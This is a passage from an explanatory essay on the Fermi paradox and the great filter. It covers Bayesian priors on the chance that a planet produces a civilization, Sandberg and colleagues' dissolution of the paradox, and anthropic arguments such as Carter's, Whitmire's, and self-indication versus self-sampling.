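| Equal, log-uniform | 1.9 × 10^-10 | 2.4 × 10^-8 | 3.4 × 10^-8 |

Both independent priors support Hanson and Bostrom, but discovering simple life would lower the expected q only modestly. Even if life begins easily, s could be tiny, so the filter could still lie between simple life and us. Discovering a civilization like ours would rule that out and make it almost certain that q is extremely small.

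The result reverses when the three probabilities are equal. The silence then requires their common value to be no more than about 5 × 10^-8, because its cube is about 10^-22. Much smaller values, down to 10^-100, fit the silence equally well. Finding simple life counts strongly against those very small values, since life would then hardly ever begin. The discovery is good news because it raises the likely common value, and q with it, but q is still only one in 40 million.

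Verendel and Häggström suggest that such a correlation could exist if some possible universes are generally favorable to complexity and others are generally sterile. They consider exact equality too extreme, but show that the reversal can still hold when the prior also gives a small weight to unequal values. Their result shows that Hanson and Bostrom's conclusion depends on an assumption about how the probabilities are related. A partial correlation between r and s is plausible because both depend on chemistry and planetary conditions. It is harder to see why chemistry that easily produces life would also make civilizations much better at surviving or expanding, so the independent priors seem closer to the truth for q.

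### What searches could show

Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, estimate how many habitable planets astronomers would have to examine to learn where the filter lies. They imagine one telescope that looks for signs of life, such as oxygen together with methane, and another that looks for industrial gases or waste heat from planet-wide technology. "Technology" in the table means the share of inhabited planets that show signs of this technology.

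| Finding | Planets to examine | Where the filter would be, according to Haqq-Misra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Life common, technology common | About 50 | In our past, or nowhere |
| Life common, technology rare | About 100 | In our recent past or our future |
| Life rare, technology common | About 300 | Probably at the origin of life |
| Life rare, technology rare | About 3,000 | Unclear, with Earth perhaps alone and a later filter still possible |

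The larger version of LUVOIR, a proposed space telescope, could have studied about 60 rocky planets in habitable zones. If it found no life, up to 5 percent of such planets could still have life, at 95 percent confidence. If a second telescope found no technology on the same planets, up to 64 percent of inhabited planets could still have it, because perhaps only three of the 60 would be inhabited. A limit of 5 percent accounts for little more than one of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude, so finding nothing would reveal little about where the rest of the filter lies.

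It would also be hard to tell whether technology was rare because civilizations seldom arise or because they soon disappear. If every inhabited planet had detectable technology for 10,000 years out of five billion, only one in 500,000 would have it at any given time. A survey of 100 planets could therefore show that long-lasting technology is uncommon, but not whether short-lived civilizations are uncommon too.

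Haqq-Misra and colleagues would welcome the discovery that technology is common, because it would mean that many civilizations had found a sustainable way to use large amounts of energy. Their view is compatible with Hanson's view that signals from another civilization would be bad news, because they are concerned with survival and he is concerned with visible expansion. If many civilizations had lasted a long time, ours would have a better chance of lasting too, but most of the filter against visible expansion would still be ahead of us, since none of them had visibly expanded across space. Haqq-Misra and colleagues accept a version of this when they consider a galaxy where life is rare but most inhabited planets have technology. One of their explanations is that travel between the stars is impossible and every civilization stays in its own planetary system.

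## What follows when the probabilities are unknown

The chance that a habitable planet produces a civilization could currently be almost anything below 1, though searches may eventually narrow the range. How strongly a large number of planets suggests that other civilizations exist depends on how small a chance the prior allows.

A log-uniform prior from 10^-100 to 1 on the chance that a planet produces a civilization puts 1 percent of the probability on each order of magnitude. With 10^11 planets, the expected number of civilizations is below one if the chance per planet is below 10^-11, which has a probability of 89 percent under this prior. With 10^22 planets, the threshold moves to 10^-22, but the probability falls only to 78 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other lower limits of the prior.

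| Lower limit of the prior | Expected number below one, 10^11 planets | Expected number below one, 10^22 planets |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-22 | 50% | 0% |
| 10^-30 | 63% | 27% |
| 10^-100 | 89% | 78% |
| 10^-1000 | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Multiplying the number of planets by ten always moves the threshold by one order of magnitude. This lowers the probability by 3.3 percentage points if the prior covers 30 orders of magnitude, but by only 0.1 percentage points if it covers a thousand. People who agree on the number of planets can therefore disagree about whether it matters if their priors cover different ranges.

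With a uniform prior, the large number of planets would settle the question, because the prior almost rules out very small chances. But Brewer points out that it also treats a chance between 0.49 and 0.51 as just as plausible as one between 0 and 0.02, which is a strong assumption about a quantity that could easily be one in a million.

### Nine uncertain factors

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox arises because people multiply best guesses as if they were known values. In their simplest example, the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2.

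The best guess for each of the nine factors is 0.1, which makes their product one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none would be 3.7 × 10^-44.

If a computer instead draws each of the nine factors at random from its range, multiplies them and repeats this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21 percent of cases. The expected number of civilizations still averages 100, but a minority of draws with very high values pulls that average up. The median is only about 9, and about a quarter of draws give less than 1.

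The example shows how badly best guesses can mislead, but its factors are not uncertain enough to make an empty observable universe plausible. With 10^22 stars instead of 10^11, the same nine factors give only about a one in 55 million chance that the expected number is below one. To raise that chance substantially, at least one factor has to be far more uncertain.

### Recombining published estimates

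Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of published estimates made with the Drake equation. The estimated number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64 percent of the estimates were above 100. Anyone who accepted one of these higher estimates would find it baffling that we have detected no other civilizations.

They then separated the estimates into their factors and recombined them at random, taking the rate of star formation from one author, the fraction of planets with life from another, and so on. The new estimates had a mean of 53 million civilizations and a median of 100, but also a long tail of very low values that spanned more than 30 orders of magnitude. In 30 percent of cases the expected number of civilizations in the galaxy was below one, which they treat as our being alone in it. In 10 percent it was below 10^-10, low enough for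 us to be alone in the observable universe.

The second figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 20 percent, because it depends on a handful of very low guesses. Some of these guesses are not independent evidence about biology. Tipler's, for example, is based on the absence of alien probes, so a prior that includes it already reflects part of the evidence from silence.

### Ranges for current knowledge

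For their main result, Sandberg and colleagues chose their own ranges. Six of the seven factors have log-uniform priors:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| New stars per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of intelligent civilizations that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
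| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10^10 |

The remaining factor is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" derives it from the average number of origins of life per planet and gives that number a log-normal prior, which is a bell curve over orders of magnitude. The median is 1. The standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how much had to come together by chance for life to begin. About two thirds of the probability therefore lies between 10^-50 and 10^50. Any value far above 1 means that practically every habitable planet has life.

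With these ranges, the mean number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The probability that we are alone is 52 percent for the galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe. The mean can therefore be very high even when there is about an even chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

The origin of life accounts for nearly all of this. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, the two probabilities fell only to 41 and 32 percent. In this model, the observable universe can be empty only if the chance of life is very low. Multiplying the lowest values of the other six factors gives 10^-5 civilizations per galaxy, so the number falls below 10^-10 only if life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in 100,000.

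### How the silence changes the estimate

These probabilities do not yet account for our having seen no other civilizations. To include this, Sandberg and colleagues multiply the prior probability of each possible number of civilizations by the chance of seeing nothing if that number were correct, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Crowded galaxies lose most of their probability, and empty ones become more likely. How much the probabilities change depends on what "seeing nothing" means.

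| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median fraction of planets with life | Median years detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| Nobody within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10^-6 | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in the infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^-19 | 900,000 |
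| No lasting settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^-38 | 1,000,000 |

The first two kinds of evidence rule out only a galaxy where civilizations are very common. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) gives a general framework for using failed signal searches to limit the factors of the Drake equation, but a search has to cover far more than a thousand stars to provide much evidence about rare civilizations. The infrared row is based on an assumed 50 percent chance that galaxy-wide civilizations are possible and an assumed 1 percent chance that a given civilization becomes one.

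The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence because a single expanding civilization could have reached us from anywhere in the galaxy. But it is also the evidence most open to doubt, since settlements may die out or escape notice. Sandberg and colleagues allow for a shared reason why we would miss every civilization, but leave it out of these figures. A 50 percent chance of such a reason would lower the figures in the last row from 99.6 to about 67 percent for the galaxy and from 85 to about 53 percent for the observable universe.

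Nearly all of the change is in the factor for the origin of life. In the last row, its median drops by a factor of about 10^37, while the median time for which civilizations stay detectable hardly changes. The product of the factors must be low to fit the silence, and the most likely explanation for a low product is the factor that was already likely to be extremely small. A factor that spans only a few orders of magnitude can't lower the product much, even at its lowest value.

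Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. The ranges partly guarantee this conclusion, because a filter of 22 orders of magnitude could never come from the last two factors, which together span only ten. Sandberg and colleagues say that the conclusion could change if the uncertainty about earlier steps shrank below about seven orders of magnitude, or if the fraction of civilizations that become detectable turned out to be radically uncertain. For example, someone who takes seriously the possibility that one technology destroys every civilization should give that fraction a much longer lower tail.

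### What it means to dissolve the paradox

A paradox requires a confident expectation that conflicts with what we see. If a reasonable person would have given an empty universe a 38 percent probability before looking, finding no one doesn't conflict with that expectation. Sandberg and colleagues call the paradox dissolved in this sense. They do not claim that we are alone or identify the step that makes civilizations rare.

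Their figures also show how surprising the silence should have been. The prior gives a 38 percent chance that the universe is empty, and the strongest update raises this to 85 percent. Because an empty universe always looks silent, the prior probability of seeing no settlers is 38 divided by 85, or about 45 percent, which makes their absence slightly less likely than not.

This does not replace the great filter or make it smaller. If we are alone because life hardly ever begins, the whole path is still enormously improbable. But the filter is probably early, and it no longer needs a special explanation, such as a rule of concealment or a disaster that no civilization escapes. Hanson was puzzled because every step looks fairly easy. Sandberg and colleagues answer that nobody ever had good grounds for thinking so.

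Fermi's question stays open, as some readers point out, because our universe has one set of values and we still want to know which is low. That is an ordinary scientific question that laboratory work on RNA or a survey of other planets can address.

### The lower tail

The most serious objection is that the main result depends on how wide a range is chosen for the origin of life. The table changes only the standard deviation of that range, keeping its median of one origin per planet and the other six ranges the same. The probabilities are approximate.

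| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 45% |

A recent rerun shows how easily this choice can affect the answer. With the same stated ranges, Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, got 48 percent for the galaxy and 26 percent for the observable universe, instead of 52 and 38. They attribute the gap to an unusually flat tail in the original. It may simply be a matter of units. A standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms is only about 22 orders of magnitude, which would give about 27 percent for the observable universe. (Baak and Snoek go on to argue that our own existence rules out much of the tail, which is a separate question.)

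Even a wider tail would not raise the probability of being alone above one half in this model, because half of the prior always lies above one origin of life per planet. Sandberg and colleagues chose this generous median to make their argument harder to establish. With a median of 10^-50 and the same spread, the probability would be about 77 percent. Their wide spread raises the probability of being alone and their high median lowers it, and there is little evidence for either choice.

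Spahn and Teufl make nearly the opposite choice. In their simulations, the average wait for life on a habitable planet ranges from one million to ten billion years, a span of only four orders of magnitude. Even with the longest wait, a planet that stays habitable for ten billion years has a 63 percent chance of producing life. Silence then has to come from other parts of the model. The combinations that give at most a 5 percent chance of contact tend to have long waits for life or intelligence, frequent extinctions of all life, or short-lived civilizations. These combinations form a continuum instead of separate types of explanation. This is a reasonable way to explore radio silence within 500 light-years, but it can't test whether life is extremely rare, because the prior excludes that possibility.

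### Correlated factors and alternative routes

Sandberg and colleagues treated the factors as independent. They tested two ways the factors could be linked, gamma-ray bursts and the spread of life between planets, and found that neither changed the results much.

Stronger correlations could matter, especially for a large region. Suppose that all nine factors in the nine-factor example share a single unknown value between 0 and 0.2, instead of varying independently. The chance that the expected number of civilizations in the galaxy is below one rises only from 25 to 30 percent, but for 10^22 stars it rises from one in 55 million to about 2 percent. This is because one low value now makes all nine factors low, which would otherwise require a coincidence. The average number of civilizations in the galaxy also rises, from 100 to about 5,000, so correlation makes both extremes more likely. It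 can also change how later discoveries affect our own prospects, as in Verendel and Häggström's prior with equal probabilities.

Another objection is that learning about a new way for life to begin can wrongly lengthen the lower tail of the distribution for the fraction of planets with life. That fraction can't exceed 1 but has no clear lower limit, so extra uncertainty tends to stretch the distribution downward. Yet a new route to life can only make life more common.

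The mistake comes from treating alternative routes to life like successive steps. The chances of steps multiply, but the chances of routes roughly add when they are small, so the most likely route contributes most of the total. Suppose there were ten independent routes, each with a chance of producing life on a given planet drawn log-uniformly between 10^-100 and 1. The expected number of planets with life among 10^22 would be below one only if all ten chances were below 10^-22. The probability of that is 0.78^10, or about 8 percent, compared with 47 percent for three routes and 78 percent for one.

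Our uncertainties about different routes to life are probably correlated, however. If every route needs a long molecule to form by chance, they could all be nearly impossible for the same reason. The calculation still shows the risk of treating a wide prior for one imagined pathway as a prior for life in general.

### Nearly empty or nearly full

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, derive a prior from a model of births and deaths. They imagine a fixed number of places that a civilization could occupy, which might be planets or star systems. Civilizations appear in empty places at one average rate and disappear from occupied places at another. In the long run births balance deaths, and the occupied fraction is

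F = r ÷ (1 + r)

where r is the birth rate per empty place divided by the death rate per occupied place. If r is 0.01, about 1 percent of places are occupied. If r is 1, half are, and if r is 100, 99 percent are. Beyond that, a higher birth rate makes little difference because hardly any places are left.

Since r could span many orders of magnitude, they give it a log-uniform prior. This makes the probability density of F proportional to

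1 ÷ (F × (1 − F))

which is high near 0 and near 1, and low in between. Statisticians call it the Haldane prior, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. If r lies between 10^-10 and 10^10, for example, there is only a 20 percent chance that F is between 1 and 99 percent. The other 80 percent is split evenly between a nearly empty galaxy and a nearly full one.

Kipping and Lewis then rule out the nearly full case, because we have found no other civilizations and Earth itself had no technological civilization for most of its history. That leaves a narrow range for an optimist. A search of 10,000 stars has a good chance of success only if F is at least about 10^-4, but r might be 10^-30. Searching all 10^11 stars in the galaxy would then raise the chance of success by a factor of ten million, but only to 10^-19. If r were 10^-10, the same search would find about ten civilizations. Kipping and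 Lewis do not extend this pessimism to life in general, because a galaxy full of simple life is consistent with what astronomers have seen.

They consider two main ways out. The galaxy might not have reached a balance, for instance because a civilization is filling it now. But filling it would take less than about a billion years, so we would have to be living during a fairly brief transition. Alternatively, most of the universe could be full while we live in a region that expansion has not yet reached, as in the model of grabby civilizations.

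The model is useful because it explains how a wide range of rates leads to two extremes. But it doesn't independently support the pessimistic conclusion, since a log-uniform prior for r is mathematically the same as a Haldane prior for F. Another prior, with density proportional to 1 ÷ √(F × (1 − F)), also has peaks at 0 and 1. Under that prior, the chance that F is below 10^-11 is only about two in a million, so the galaxy would almost certainly contain other civilizations. Kipping and Lewis mention this prior but see no clear reason to prefer it. Two peaks are therefore not enough to make an empty galaxy likely, because the lower peak must also have much of its probability at extremely small values of F.

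A reader of Centauri Dreams objects that the answer also depends on how one defines the starting population. If "Earth-like" is defined in enough detail, life might begin on nearly every Earth-like planet, but under a looser definition it would begin on only a small fraction of them. A prior concentrated on fractions near 0 or 1 cannot be right for every definition. A narrower definition also covers fewer planets, so a fraction near 1 need not mean that many planets are inhabited.

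### Priors with no natural lower limit

In a 2014 book, the physicist Max Tegmark used an even simpler prior, in which the typical distance between neighboring civilizations is equally likely to have any order of magnitude. The absence of civilizations in our galaxy suggests that this distance is more than about 10^21 meters, and the edge of the observable universe is about 10^27 meters away. Only six orders of magnitude lie between the two, while the range beyond the edge has no obvious end. Tegmark concluded that the nearest civilization is probably too far away for us ever to see.

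Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, explains that hardly any evidence could overcome a log-uniform prior with no reasonable lower limit. Physics allows only a finite number of arrangements of the observable universe, which suggests a smallest possible chance per planet of about 10^-(10^122). A log-uniform prior that extends this far gives a probability of about 10^-122 that anyone else exists in the observable universe. Even if astronomers reported a clear detection, it would always be more likely that they had made a mistake or that the report was a hallucination.

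Lacki illustrates this with an imaginary survey that finds one civilization among ten billion planets. Someone whose log-uniform prior has a lower limit of 10^-(10^100) would give the discovery only about a 10^-10 probability of being real, even if the chance of a false report were as low as 10^-90. Such a prior does not describe open-minded ignorance well, because no possible observation could change it.

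Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If each condition has an even chance of holding, ten conditions give a chance of about one in a thousand and a hundred give about 10^-30. We don't know even the order of magnitude of the number of conditions, so Lacki gives it a log-uniform prior, which makes 10 to 100 conditions as likely as 100 to 1,000. The resulting prior is uniform in the logarithm of the logarithm of the chance per planet. It allows extraordinarily small chances but still puts a useful amount of probability on chances near 1.

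The probability that others exist among N planets is then approximately

ln(1 + ln N) ÷ ln(1 + M)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the smallest allowed chance per planet is e^-M. Lacki takes M to be about 4 × 10^9, from the number of possible genome sequences. With 4.9 × 10^20 rocky planets, the probability that another intelligent species exists in the part of the universe we can see is 18 percent.

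The number of planets hardly matters in this formula, because it appears inside two logarithms. With only the Milky Way's 6 × 10^10 habitable planets, the probability would be about 15 percent. Lacki also considers the largest number of separate opportunities that physics might allow, 4 × 10^119, which raises the probability only to 25 percent.

The lower limit still matters, though much less than with a log-uniform prior. For rocky planets, the probability is 1.4 percent if M is the number of possible states of the whole observable universe, and 33 percent if it is only the number of possible shapes of proteins. Combining the second limit with the largest number of opportunities gives 47 percent. Lacki's prior favors our being alone, but not so strongly that we couldn't believe a discovery. With this prior, we would accept the civilization in the imaginary survey as real if the chance of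 a false report were well below one in 10,000.

### Ignorance about nature

None of these percentages is a measured frequency. Life has some actual chance of beginning on a planet like Earth, and a prior only describes how unsure we are about that chance. A wide prior is not evidence that the actual chance is near the low end of the range, just as we can infer little about how fast real proteins fold from the number of shapes they could take.

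Sandberg and colleagues accept this, and call their conclusion "a statement about our state of knowledge, rather than a new measurement." Such a statement is enough to answer the Fermi paradox, which is a claim about what we should have expected, but not to show that we are probably alone. Because there is no agreed way to choose the lower tail, a figure of 38 percent is best read as a reason to take the possibility of an empty universe seriously.

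It also suggests that evidence about the chance per planet would be more useful than finding more planets. Under the log-uniform prior that reaches down to 10^-100, going from 10^11 planets to 10^22 lowers the probability that the expected number is below one by 11 percentage points. If biologists could show that the chance per planet is at least 10^-30, that probability would fall from 78 to 27 percent for 10^22 planets.

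## What humanity's own existence shows

At least one planet has produced a technological civilization. We might be able to use this fact to set a minimum value for p, the chance that a habitable planet produces one, which laboratory work has not yet done. But we could never have found that our own planet had no civilization, so it is unclear how much we learn from finding that it has one.

### Carter's selection argument

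The problem is the observation selection effect that Cowie compares to a marble turning red when you touch it. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter 1983) explains this kind of bias with a mousetrap. Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and you want to know whether mice or rats are mostly responsible. You set a trap and catch a mouse. If the trap is too small for a rat, this is little evidence against the rats, because you would probably have caught a mouse whichever animal was mostly responsible.

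Carter applies the same reasoning to life. Whether life is common or very rare on habitable planets, the first inhabited planet that anyone studies is their own, so finding life there does not tell them which is true. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other, and here its probability is 1 under both. A second planet chosen at random would be informative, because it could turn out to be lifeless. Francis Crick had made the same point in 1981 and suggested calling the mistake "the statistical fallacy".

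If Carter is right, our existence leaves a p of 10^-30 as plausible as it was before, provided that some planet would still have had observers.

### Whitmire's objection

Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, agrees that we had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but denies that this makes life on Earth uninformative. This objection draws on the "problem of old evidence", which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once you know that something happened, its probability is 1 whatever theory you hold, so it seems unable to support any theory. Yet physicists counted a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity, although astronomers had known about it for decades. Glymour's remedy is to ask how probable the evidence was before anyone had it.

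Whitmire illustrates this with a coin that has landed heads three times. Suppose you thought it equally likely to be a fair coin or one with two heads. If you gave the three heads a probability of 1 because they had already happened, you would learn nothing from them. But before the tosses, their probability was 1/8 with a fair coin and 1 with a two-headed one. The probability that the coin is fair therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/9. Whitmire argues that we should likewise assess the probability of life on Earth as of the time when Earth was one lifeless planet among many. Life was more likely to begin here if it begins easily.

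In the 2025 paper, Whitmire corrected how the earlier one had set its priors and quantified the result. The time that life needs to begin depends on chemistry, while the time for which a planet stays habitable depends mostly on its star. Unrelated timescales are seldom similar. Of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, for example, only 38 are within a factor of ten of one year. Life should therefore usually need either much less time to begin than a planet has or much more. If it needs much less, life was almost certain to begin on Earth, but if it needs much more, Whitmire puts the chance at less than one in ten. If both cases seemed equally likely beforehand, the fact that life did begin on Earth raises the probability that it begins easily to above 91 percent.

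Whitmire is right that evidence doesn't become worthless because it is old or concerns our own existence. Our existence is excellent evidence that no asteroid sterilized Earth a million years ago. But Carter's argument depends on whether anyone would have been there to observe the other outcome, not on the age of the evidence. Whoever tossed the coin would also have been there to see tails, but nobody would have been there to see a lifeless Earth.

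Imagine a large number of rooms, each with a sleeping person and a coin. The sleeper wakes only if the coin lands heads three times. If you are a sleeper and wake up, you have good evidence that the coins have two heads, because with fair coins you would probably still be asleep. Now suppose the rooms start out empty, and three heads create a new person. With enough rooms, fair coins will also produce people, and each of them will find that the coin landed heads three times. Whitmire's calculation treats us like the sleepers, as if we had been waiting on Earth to see whether life would begin, while Carter's treats us like the new people.

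In another of Whitmire's analogies, a couple has an 85 percent chance of conceiving within a year without contraception and a 1 percent chance with it. If both kinds of couple are equally common, the probability that your parents were not using contraception is 99 percent. This inference is sound because both kinds of couple exist and one kind has most of the children. Easy life and hard life, however, are rival descriptions of a single universe. The 2025 paper instead asks whether human conception is easy in general, which is a closer match but raises the same dispute as the empty rooms.

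If Whitmire's method is correct, it also has much stronger implications than the 91 percent figure suggests. If the chance of life on a planet like Earth were 10^-30, the evidence would favor an easy origin by 10^30 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Our existence alone would then practically rule out all the very low probabilities of life that make an empty universe plausible.

### A limit of 0.051 civilizations

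Baak and Snoek use Whitmire's argument to cut off that tail. They treat the Drake equation as a prediction of how many communicating civilizations exist, including ours, so an acceptable prediction has to leave a reasonable chance of at least one. If the expected number in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). They reject any value of n that makes this chance less than 5 percent:

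1. 1 − e^(−n) = 0.05
2. e^(−n) = 0.95
3. n = −ln 0.95, or about 0.051

Scaling the limit down by the number of stars gives only 8 × 10^-13 for the Milky Way, so we could still be alone in the Galaxy.

They then apply the limit to their rerun of the simulation by Sandberg and colleagues. The table shows the share of the parameter space in which the expected number of civilizations is below one, which they take to mean that we are alone.

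| Region | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 48% | 32% |
| Observable universe | 26% | 2.4% |

The limit removes about a quarter of the simulated cases, including nearly all of those in which the observable universe was empty. The result does not depend much on the choice of 5 percent as the threshold. Weighting every case by its chance of producing at least one civilization instead would have lowered the probability that we are alone in the observable universe even further, to less than 1 percent.

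An expected number above one does not guarantee that we have company. Given that one civilization exists, the chance that there is at least one more is

(1 − (1 + n)e^(−n)) ÷ (1 − e^(−n))

This gives 2.5 percent when n is 0.051, 42 percent when n is 1, and 92 percent when n is 4. Baak and Snoek take 1 as their baseline because we know of one civilization and have detected no others. Only the lack of other detections counts against a large n, since our existence shows that there is at least one civilization, which is even more probable when n is 1,000 than when n is 1.

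Baak and Snoek acknowledge that, apart from that baseline, the analysis leaves out the observed silence. Including it would remove many of the cases with numerous civilizations and so raise the share in which we are alone. Giving the absence of settlers as much weight as Sandberg and colleagues did would raise the 2.4 percent to very roughly 15 percent. Baak and Snoek also grant that the whole analysis depends on the premise that humanity's existence is informative, which remains in dispute.

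### A universe larger than we can see

Baak and Snoek base the limit on every star in the observable universe rather than on the Milky Way alone, arguing that the number of civilizations grows with the number of suitable stars. But the same reasoning applies to stars farther away, and matter could continue far beyond what we can see. Observers out there would have their own observable universe, which would always contain at least one civilization, their own.

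Suppose, for illustration, that the whole universe has 10^60 habitable planets. The table uses Frank and Sullivan's count for the part we can see.

| Chance per planet (p) | Expected civilizations in the observable universe | Expected civilizations in the whole universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | 4 × 10^11 | 10^50 |
| 10^-30 | 4 × 10^-9 | 10^30 |
| 10^-50 | 4 × 10^-29 | 10^10 |
| 10^-70 | 4 × 10^-49 | 10^-10 |

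In the first three rows, at least one civilization is practically certain to exist. In the second and third, almost every civilization is alone in its own observable universe. Only in the last row would the existence of any civilization be surprising. If we apply the 5 percent rule to all 10^60 planets, p must be at least 5 × 10^-62, which allows an expected number of civilizations as low as 2 × 10^-40 in the observable universe. In an infinite universe, any fixed chance above zero would be enough.

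A very large number of stars can therefore be consistent both with life existing elsewhere and with our being isolated here. In Totani's calculation for RNA, for example, a particular sequence of 40 letters forms about once per 10^39 stars. A universe of 10^45 stars would then have about a million origins of life, but the chance of a second origin in the part we can see would be about 2 × 10^-17. The astronaut who says aliens must exist because there are so many stars could be right about the whole universe, even if nobody ever detects one.

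Nobody knows how large the whole universe is. Baak and Snoek's limit would hold if the universe ended just beyond what we can see, but this makes the limit partly a claim about cosmology. Someone unsure of the universe's size could take our existence as evidence that the universe is large rather than that p is high.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

This reply assumes that we should ask only whether anyone exists somewhere. It may also matter how many observers there are. Philosophers disagree about this, and two of the main rules are:

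- The self-sampling assumption: reason as if you were a random member of the group of all observers who actually exist. Philosophers call the group that you count the reference class.
- The self-indication assumption: reason as if you were a random member of the group of all observers who might have existed. If one possible world has ten times as many observers in your situation as another, it becomes ten times as probable.

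Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* describes a thought experiment from John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms without knowing its number. Self-sampling leaves heads and tails equally likely, while self-indication favors tails by 100 to 1, since tails creates a hundred times as many people. You then learn that you are in room 7. Self-sampling now favors heads by 100 to 1, because a number that low would be unusual among a thousand. Self-indication now gives even odds, because either result would have put exactly one person in room 7.

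If the number of planets is fixed, self-indication makes a tenfold higher p ten times as probable. This has the same effect as Whitmire's calculation, although Whitmire mentions self-indication only as possible further support and calls it controversial. Self-sampling agrees with Carter if all the observers in the reference class are at our stage and at least some exist whatever p is. Verendel and Häggström side with Carter but write that "the jury is still out" and that the answer seems to depend on which of these assumptions is correct.

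Self-indication also counters the argument from a larger universe. With 10^60 planets, a p of 10^-30 and a p of 10^-50 both make it practically certain that observers exist, but the first produces 10^20 times as many, so self-indication favors it by 10^20 to 1. This comparison doesn't work in an infinite universe, because both values give infinitely many observers.

The best-known objection to self-indication is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything down to two, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. It is hard to believe that anyone could learn so much about physics just by existing, which is a good reason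 to doubt a minimum for p that depends on self-indication. A weakness of self-sampling is that its answer can change with the choice of reference class.

Brewer and colleagues propose avoiding both problems by multiplying the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists by the chance of picking that person at random from all observers. Doubling the number of observers of every kind doubles the first probability and halves the second, so the result depends only on the proportions of each kind of observer, not on the total population.

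Brewer and colleagues imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. Her birthplace is some evidence that Wales has more people. If she had assigned a uniform prior to Wales's share of the combined population, the probability that Wales has more people would rise from 1/2 to 3/4. But she would learn nothing about the size of the combined population unless she already thought it was related to Wales's share.

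This method does not raise the probability of a high p merely because a high p would produce more observers. Our existence is then evidence only against values of p so low that the whole universe would probably have no observers. Brewer and colleagues argue that any large enough reference class leads to the same important conclusions, but so far they support this with intuitive arguments instead of a formal theory.

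### Grace's argument for a late filter

Self-indication makes p look high. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, argues that this is bad news for our future, for the same reason that finding extraterrestrial life could be. Given the silence, a higher p requires a lower q, the chance that a civilization like ours becomes visible.

Suppose pq must be about 10^-22 to explain the silence. The filter could be entirely early, with p at 10^-22 and q close to 1, or half of it could be late, with p and q each at 10^-11. The second possibility gives 10^11 times as many civilizations at our stage, so self-indication multiplies its odds by 10^11. Even someone who had given it a one in a billion chance would end up favoring it by about 100 to 1.

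Grace examined three principles for this kind of reasoning, at most one of which can be correct. All three suggested that humanity faces a greater risk of extinction than people would otherwise think, although one of them, self-sampling, gave different results for some parameters. Self-sampling can favor a late filter because a civilization that spread across space could have an enormous population. If such civilizations were common, nearly all observers would live after the expansion, so it would be surprising to find ourselves before it. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity's future population is probably not enormous because we find ourselves early in human history.

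Self-indication normally cancels the doomsday argument, because a world with a long future also has more people whom you might have been. Grace's post *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains why this cancellation fails for the great filter. We are unsure both how many observers exist at our stage on other planets and how many will exist later. Self-sampling favors worlds in which a large share of all observers are at our stage. Self-indication multiplies that share by the total number of observers, which gives the number at our stage. That number is highest if civilizations like ours are common, and the silence then requires nearly all of them to stop before they become visible.

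The self-sampling argument for a late filter depends on the reference class. If we count only observers at our own stage, later populations do not affect our share, and the argument fails. The self-indication argument does not depend on the reference class.

### Slow ships and low odds

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that Hanson and colleagues implicitly used self-sampling in their model of grabby civilizations. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, apply self-indication to a similar model, in which civilizations expand at a speed v and one like ours can arise only in space that is still empty. The number of civilizations that find themselves in our situation is proportional to

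γ × e^(−γqv³s)

- γ (gamma) sets the rate at which civilizations at our stage arise in empty space.
- s is a constant that reflects the history of planet formation and the expansion of the universe.
- The exponential is the fraction of space that is still empty.

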